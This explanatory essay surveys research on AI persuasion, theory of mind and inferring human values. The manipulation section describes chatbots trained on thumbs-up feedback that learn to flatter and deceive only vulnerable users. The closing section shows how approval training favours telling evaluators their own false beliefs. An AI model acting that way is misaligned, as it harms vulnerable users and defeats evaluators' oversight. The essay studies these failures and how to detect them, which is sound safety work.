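Giving a target more facts can backfire when some of them hurt the persuader's case. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, built a game called MindGames around this problem. The persuader has to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, development speed and public trust, which makes nine facts in total. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. Learning two particular facts will win the target over, but learning all four will make it choose a different proposal.

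The target is a simple program that always picks the proposal that best fits its preferences and the facts it has. It truthfully answers questions about what it knows and wants but volunteers nothing. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, sometimes repeating one, wins with a probability of

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding the two harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then revealing both helpful ones. The probability peaks at 7.5% with six facts and falls to about 0.6% with 20.

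In half of the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of these games, and people won 22%. When the persuader had to find this out by asking, people won 29% and o1-preview did no better than chance.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a newer model, o3, and then replaced the program with human targets. The table gives the percentage of games each persuader won.

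| Target | People, target's mind hidden | People, target's mind shown | o3, target's mind hidden | o3, target's mind shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29 | 22 | 6 | 65 |
| People with assigned preferences | 34 | 35 | 51 | 66 |
| People with their own preferences | 37 | 54 | 43 | 94 |

When o3 played against the program, it could usually work out which facts to reveal if it knew what the target believed and wanted, but it was bad at finding this out. When this information was hidden, o3 asked fewer questions per game than people did (4.7 versus 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 versus 2.5). Moore and colleagues think o3 may have learned which approaches are associated with success without modelling how beliefs and desires cause choices. They accept that poor planning or memory could also explain the result. Similarly, in the story about Mary and the mouldy chips, models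 predicted behaviour much better after being reminded of what she knew.

When o3 played against people with assigned preferences whose minds were hidden from it, it asked only 0.4 questions per game but won about half the time. Moore and colleagues calculated that the program, given the same facts, would have accepted o3's proposal in only 2% of those games. People were easier to persuade partly because they volunteered information and could choose the persuader's proposal when it left them no worse off. Their choice served their assigned preferences better than the program's would have in 19% of games and never served them worse, so they were not simply making mistakes.

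There were few games with human targets, and the researchers excluded about 60% of them, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match their own preferences. The 94% figure comes from just 18 games. The o3 model also dates from early 2025, and newer models may ask better questions. The experiments still show that a persuader can succeed with people while failing against a target whose particular mind it has to learn, so success at persuasion is poor evidence of an accurate model of the target.

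### Changing beliefs through action

An AI agent can also change what someone believes without saying anything to them, by controlling what they see. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally-Anne task, so that the model had to produce Sally's false belief rather than predict it. It had to do this by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. Some goals concerned beliefs about beliefs, such as making Liam think that Ava believes something false.

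Slater and colleagues gave six models 600 of these tasks and had 40 people attempt 15 each. GPT-5 completed about 80% and was the only model to outperform people. On tasks involving a false belief, GPT-5 again completed 80%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 48% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%, while the older Claude 3.5 Haiku failed them all. Most of the models answered questions about such beliefs correctly far more often than they created them, but GPT-5 did about equally well at both.

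More capable models had therefore become much better at planning what others would believe. But the characters in these tasks went wherever the model sent them and had no aims of their own. They all believed whatever they saw, so the model could apply one rule to every character and never had to learn how they differed, whereas persuaders in MindGames had to learn such differences. GPT-5's success also varied more than people's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding, although the underlying tasks were the same.

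All the models, like the people, were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign for safety, since deception usually requires producing false beliefs. However, the difference was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other models.

### Learning whom to manipulate

A model can also learn to manipulate people without anyone asking it to. Companies can train a chatbot on its users' reactions, such as a thumbs up, which makes it more likely to write whatever earned approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

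Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 20 are vulnerable. Suppose also that telling users their worst ideas are brilliant raises the chance of a thumbs up from 60% to 90% among the vulnerable, but lowers it from 80% to 30% among the rest. Flattering everyone would gain the chatbot 6 thumbs up and lose it 490, while flattering only the 20 would gain the same 6 and lose none. Training that rewards approval will therefore favour using any cue that separates the two groups.

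The cue has to be fairly accurate, because vulnerable users are rare. If it picks out 18 of the 20 vulnerable users but also 11 of the other 980, the chatbot gains 5.4 thumbs up and loses 5.5, so the tactic no longer increases its total. But the chatbot doesn't have to model why these users like flattery, what else they want or what will happen to them. Like the horse Clever Hans, it needs only a cue that goes with the reward. Real users may give less obvious cues than simulated ones, which would make them harder to target.

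This kind of manipulation is hard to detect. If an inspector reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users and 2% of users are vulnerable, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 is vulnerable. The chatbot's average behaviour would also look good. An inspector would do better to look for vulnerable users and compare how the chatbot treats them with how it treats others.

### Building AI without models of people

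If knowledge of people makes manipulation easier, developers could try to build AI without that knowledge. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) give reasons for caution about human models. They use the term to cover both models of human values learned from what people say, do or approve of, and models that imitate other parts of human thinking. The *February 2019 Newsletter* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, summarises their proposal as prioritising "approaches that work well in the absence of human models".

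The main argument for the proposal is that a system that has learned very little about people is much further from being able to manipulate them, for instance by tricking someone into launching nuclear weapons. MindGames gives this some support. The program to be persuaded could not be swayed by simply giving it many facts, so a persuader that didn't learn the program's information and preferences almost always failed. People who oversee AI systems could try to be similarly hard to persuade, and a system without a model of them would then have little chance of succeeding.

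The other experiments suggest that the protection would be incomplete. A system that knew only about railways could still overwhelm a voter with facts about them. A system rewarded for its users' approval could learn which of them to flatter, even if it started out knowing nothing about people. Developers would therefore have to prevent a system from learning from people's reactions as well as from human writing.

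Building AI without a model of people would rule out language models as developers now build them, along with most work that involves teaching, advising or negotiating. If Richens and colleagues' theorem applies to people, an agent without such a model also can't be good at steering people towards long-range goals. Nor could the system learn human values from human behaviour, so its developers would need another way to specify what it should do.

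Critics of the proposal also point out that it conflicts with human oversight. If people inspect a system's reasoning and correct what they dislike, the system is likely to learn about the inspectors to satisfy them. Preventing this could mean giving up inspection, even though inspection might make the system safer than ignorance of people would. Some critics accept that too few researchers work on the idea, but think it matters only in the unusual case where developers can do without human models. They would rather assume that AI systems will have such models and work on making those systems safe.

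The proposal is more practical for a system with a narrow technical job, such as designing a component or checking a proof, where knowledge of people adds little. For chatbots, developers could take the smaller step of not rewarding them for individual users' approval. A chatbot would still know a lot about people, but its training would no longer reward it for finding the users who are easiest to manipulate.

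## Inferring human values with a wrong model of the human

An AI system could learn what people value by watching what they do, but it would need an inverse model to infer goals from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that builds such models. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the system learns to act in ways that score highly. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two uses for the result. Developers who only want to copy someone's skill at a task can use any reward function that reproduces the skill, but developers who want to know what the person wants need one that represents those wants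 correctly.

### From a choice to a goal

People don't always choose what is best for them, so most methods assume that they usually do and sometimes slip. This assumption is known as noisy rationality or Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a))

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, U(a) is how much the person values it, and β is how reliably they choose what they value most. They choose at random when β is zero and nearly always choose the option they value most when β is large.

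Suppose a person takes $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100, although the gamble pays $50 on average. At least three explanations fit:

- Extra money matters less to them the more they get, so $100 is worth only twice as much to them as $35. The gamble is then worth the same as a certain $35, which is less than $40.
- They value every dollar equally but treat a 50% chance as if it were 35%, so the gamble again seems to be worth $35.
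- They value every dollar equally, understand the odds and made a mistake. If β is 0.1 per dollar, the Boltzmann rule gives them a 27% chance of taking the $40.

If the first explanation is right, an AI system that manages this person's savings should choose safe investments. If the second is right, it should explain the odds, because the person would be happier with riskier investments that pay more on average. If the third is right, it should ask again. A system that overestimates people's rationality, as language models have done, would tend to favor the first explanation because it makes the person's choice rational.

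Watching more choices of the same kind would expose the mistake, since the person would usually take the gamble. It wouldn't separate the first two explanations, because both predict that the person will take any certain sum above $35 and refuse any below it. A choice between $70 for certain and an even chance of $100 or $50 could separate them. If the value of money to the person rises as its 0.66th power, which fits the first explanation, the gamble is worth about $74 to them and they will take it. If they treat the chance of the better prize as 35%, the gamble will seem to be worth $67.50 and they will take the $70. But this test works only if the person has just one of these quirks and keeps it when the gamble changes.

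### Why behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this problem. They describe a person as a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

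p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Three explanations in particular fit everything a person could do:

- The planner is rational, and the person wants to do exactly what they do.
- The planner is indifferent. It produces the same behaviour whatever the person wants, and the person wants nothing.
- The planner is anti-rational and always picks the worst option, and the person wants to avoid exactly what they do.

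The person who took the $40 may therefore have wanted it, taken it by reflex, or hated taking it and done so because they always do what they hate. More observation would not settle which, because Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Solomonoff's ideal predictor could forecast someone's every choice without identifying what they wanted.

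That predictor gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs, a version of Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann used the same measure of simplicity for the planner and the reward together. Every explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The three explanations above are hardly any longer than that. The true explanation is probably much longer, because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include this difference.

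Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish the true explanation from one in which the person wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible, because the two differ by only two minus signs. A system that settled on the false explanation would predict the person's behavior perfectly but work against everything they wanted.

The result holds only for programming languages that seem reasonable, because someone could design a language in which the true explanation has a one-symbol description. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the true explanation is long. They support this with evidence that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what is rational.

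### Adding assumptions

People work out what others want every day, and often agree about it, although the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone, and suggest building some of these into AI systems. Even the weak assumption that people usually do what is reasonably good for them would rule out the anti-rational planner.

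The system could also ask people, and the person who took the $40 might say that they had misheard the odds. But an answer is also behaviour, so the system would still need an assumption about when people are honest and know their own minds. An anti-rational person would say the opposite of what they wanted. Nobody thinks people are like that, but the answers alone can't rule it out. In practice, a bigger difficulty is that people describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions.

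A system could also use what psychologists know about human biases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. A system that accounts for people's tendency to underestimate how long work takes will infer that the student wanted to finish on time. One that assumes people overvalue short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

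Recent work examines when the system needs to change the situation as well as watch. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trivial method that always reproduces a person's behaviour perfectly, by giving each action a reward equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. But this reward mixes up what the person wants with what they expect to happen next, so the method can fail when their surroundings change. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a user with a bias and an unbiased user in a suitably rescaled environment can look identical to a passive observer. Experiments can help in both cases, as the $70 offer does with the gambler.

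Other researchers have relaxed the assumptions about the person. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to infer biases from behaviour, including biases caused by what people pay attention to. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that people keep acting the same way, which is false for a beginner who is still improving.

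### What a wrong model costs

No model of a person will ever be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error does. Skalse and Abate proved that this depends on the kind of error. A wrong β does no harm if the person otherwise follows the Boltzmann rule, because it only rescales the inferred reward and leaves the order of the person's preferences unchanged. But any error about how much the person discounts the future or what their actions lead to, however small, removes the guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one. The distance between the two rewards can be about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank every way of acting identically. A distance of 0.5 makes them nearly unrelated.

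Loans show how a tiny error can do this. Suppose a system assumes that a person discounts the future at 10% a year. Getting $100 now and paying back $110 in a year would then make no difference to them, so a reward function that includes a million such loans explains their behaviour as well as one that includes none. If the person really discounts at 9%, each loan leaves them about 92 cents worse off, and a million loans could outweigh everything else they care about. This is a worst case, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that developers might avoid it by excluding absurd reward functions in advance, provided they don't also exclude the true one.

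Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they too found a bad worst case. When actions vary continuously, such as how hard a driver presses a pedal, a model of the driver can be as close to the truth as you like and still lead to an enormous error about what the driver wants. This requires the driver to have a strange quirk at exactly the pressure the system observed. Suppose only drivers in a hurry are strongly attracted to one range of pressures, which is so narrow that the quirk hardly changes how they drive. A single press in that range would be strong evidence that the driver was in a hurry, but a system that didn't know about the quirk would miss this evidence. Real people are unlikely to have quirks exactly where the data fall.

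Hong and colleagues then proved a reassuring result for people whose behaviour responds smoothly to what they want. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

where c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit on the error in the reward. Some simple navigation problems break the condition, so Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players often crashed because they failed to allow for gravity. The system had to infer where the pad was from how they flew, and its estimates improved steadily as the researchers replaced its model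 of a nearly perfect pilot with one copied from the real players.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to measuring the distance between reward functions by their numbers, because two functions whose numbers are all tiny can be very close and still rank everything in opposite orders. These objections matter little for the landing pad, where the only unknown was a position, but much more for human values, where a system would have to learn many things at once and most of the ambiguity would remain.

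How a person's errors arise also matters. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), people's biases did much more harm when the system wrongly assumed that people were Boltzmann-rational than when the system's model included those biases. For example, a short-sighted person may go to a small reward nearby because they can't see a large one further off. A system that assumes they can see both will infer that the small one is nearly as good. However, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if a person's mistakes amount to pursuing a slightly different goal, the inferred reward works about as well in new situations as the person's own behaviour would.

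*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways to improve a model of a person: adding known biases by hand and learning the biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried the second with simulated people who moved around a grid to reach rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, easily tempted, overconfident about risks, or overcautious about them. A neural network learned how these people planned, and the researchers used it to infer what the people wanted. They then measured what share of the possible reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals.

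Averaged over all the simulated people, the network collected 67% when trained to expect perfect planning and 80% when trained to expect Boltzmann rationality. When it learned from the people themselves, it collected 86–90%, depending on whether it also knew what they wanted in some of the grids. Using a network could itself reduce the amount collected. A system that used exact calculations and assumed perfect rationality collected 98% when the person was perfectly rational, but only 9% when the person followed the Boltzmann rule.

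The table shows the results for the simulated person who planned perfectly. The last column shows how often each system predicted the person's moves in new grids.

| Model of the person | Reward collected | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation, assumes rationality | 98% | 26% |
| Network that starts out rational, then learns | 89% | 64% |
| Network that learns from scratch | 3% | 72% |

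The network that predicted the person's moves best had learned almost nothing about what they wanted. Because it didn't assume that people are roughly rational, it could explain the moves by almost any mixture of goals and ways of planning, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows. The exact calculation predicted moves badly partly because several moves were often equally good. Still, developers who chose among these systems by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that was useless for helping the person.

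### Predicting moral judgements

Unlike these systems, language models are trained on a great deal of writing in which people describe what they value, what they regret and which of their actions were mistakes. The models could learn from this writing the assumptions people use to interpret one another, along with any errors in those assumptions.

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between people's moral ratings of 464 scenarios and those of GPT-3.5. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the model did well because its training text contained similar scenarios. They changed a few words in each of 30 of the original scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. The table shows average ratings for two pairs of original and reworded scenarios, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical)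 to 4 (extremely ethical).

| Action | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.9 | −3.9 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.5 | −3.8 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.4 | 3.8 |

The four models' ratings correlated 0.97 to 0.99 with people's for the original scenarios, but only 0.46 to 0.64 for the reworded ones. Centaur, the model trained specifically to predict human choices, did no better than the general model it was built from.

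Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) reply in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* that many of the reworded scenarios made little sense, such as one in which someone closes a lift door before an elderly mosquito can get in. People did disagree more about these scenarios, but about 190 people rated each version, so the averages should be accurate to within about 0.3 points. Random disagreement can't explain the drop, although people may have understood the strangest scenarios in ways the researchers did not intend. The scenarios about the beard and the prisoners are clear, and GPT-4o-mini still got them wrong.

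None of Schröder's four models was among the strongest even in 2025. Dillion and colleagues, who tested models including GPT-5 on 144 scenarios, found that models agree with people better when the scenarios are clear, and that models can predict which scenarios will confuse people. They recommend asking a model what share of people would give each rating. This captures human disagreement better than the usual method, which is to ask the model to rate the action itself, often many times, and treat its answers as if they came from a population. But the models were poor at identifying when their own predictions were wrong, so a system that relied on them would often miss cases where it should check with people.

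A model's ratings can also correlate highly with people's and still contain large errors. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared how two OpenAI models and 940 people rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly on 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

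Models can also agree with people's verdicts for different reasons. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models and two groups of people about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either reports it or keeps quiet. Both people and models rated the doctor's character higher after a report. People rated the doctor's desire to help others about the same either way (a change of −0.01 on a six-point scale), but every model rated it higher after a report, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated the doctor who reported the fraud as more hostile towards colleagues, while most models did not. A system that misjudges motives in this way might correctly predict people's verdicts on whistleblowers in general but get them wrong when the motive matters, for example when the doctor is trying to ruin a rival.

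Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models' ethical competence and found that most checked whether models matched human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios. These tests would miss the difference Wu and Dreher found.

### Knowing and caring

An AI system that could perfectly predict moral judgements might still be unsafe. People who worry about AI sometimes say that "the genie knows but doesn't care". A genie that grants a careless wish literally may understand exactly what the person meant.

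In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett challenged this way of dismissing the progress of language models. Earlier writers on AI risk had argued that human values were too complicated to write down in a form a computer could use. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 already answered ordinary moral questions sensibly. He argued that developers therefore had something close to a usable statement of human values, which another system could consult before it acted. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it pursue them.

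Barnett was mainly arguing about whether developers could have a reliable judge of outcomes, while the replies were about what goals an AI system would have. A reliable judge would be useful, but it has to stay reliable when a system searches for plans the judge rates highly, and such a search tends to find the judge's mistakes. For example, a planner that used GPT-4o-mini's ratings would have had almost as much reason to free rightfully convicted people as wrongfully convicted people. Improving the judge reduces the number of mistakes, but stronger planners search more thoroughly for the ones that remain.

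The dispute about motives is harder to settle. Chatbots usually do what people ask, which suggests that training can get a model to act on its knowledge of what people want. Sceptics answer that playing an obedient assistant is no more evidence of a model's motives than playing a cat would be. A more hopeful argument is that language models learn both their abilities and what people approve of from the same human writing, so the two may develop together. This argument weakens as developers rely more on trial-and-error training, because a model can then discover methods that no human has described or approved.

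### Learning what evaluators will approve

Developers try to make models act on human values by training them on human judgements. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers and say which is better. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Most reward models use the Boltzmann rule for two options, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

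P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the score of each answer. The model interprets a nearly even split among evaluators as a sign that two answers are about equally good. But the evaluators may have been short of time and unable to tell. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that this can lead to the wrong ranking even if most evaluators are right about every pair.

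Suppose answer A is the best, B is second and C is the worst. B and C are identical except for an obvious mistake in C, so 99% of evaluators prefer B to C. A takes a different approach that is hard to compare with the others, so only 51% prefer it to B and only 51% prefer it to C. If evaluators see every pair equally often, A will win 51% of its comparisons and B will win 74%, so the fitted scores will put B first even though most evaluators prefer A to B. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a related case, in which evaluators tend to choose one group of answers but the fitted scores favour the other.

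*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting β where a known bias is likely, instead of treating every judgement as equally rational. This requires a good model of the evaluators' biases. But if the language model itself learns such a model, it can use those biases to win approval.

Suppose evaluators have correct beliefs about 90 questions out of 100 and false beliefs about the other 10. A system that always answers truthfully will get their approval on 90, while a system that predicts what they believe and writes that will get it on all 100. Training on approval will therefore favour the second system, which tells the truth only where the evaluators already know it. More judgements from the same evaluators would only help the system predict their mistakes more accurately.

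A less capable system may not be able to do this. If it can't tell which false answers evaluators will accept, telling the truth may be its best option. As its model of the evaluators improves, it can find more questions where a false answer would be rated higher than a true one. The chatbots that learned to flatter only vulnerable users did something similar with a much cruder model of people.

The evaluators would not notice, because the false answers to those ten questions look right to them. Developers could catch the problem by including questions whose answers they know and the evaluators get wrong. A system that had learned to please the evaluators would give their wrong answers instead of the true ones. Giving evaluators better tools and more time to check answers would also leave fewer false beliefs for a system to exploit. But developers can write such test questions only when someone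 already knows the answers, and they will most want to rely on capable AI systems for questions whose answers nobody knows.
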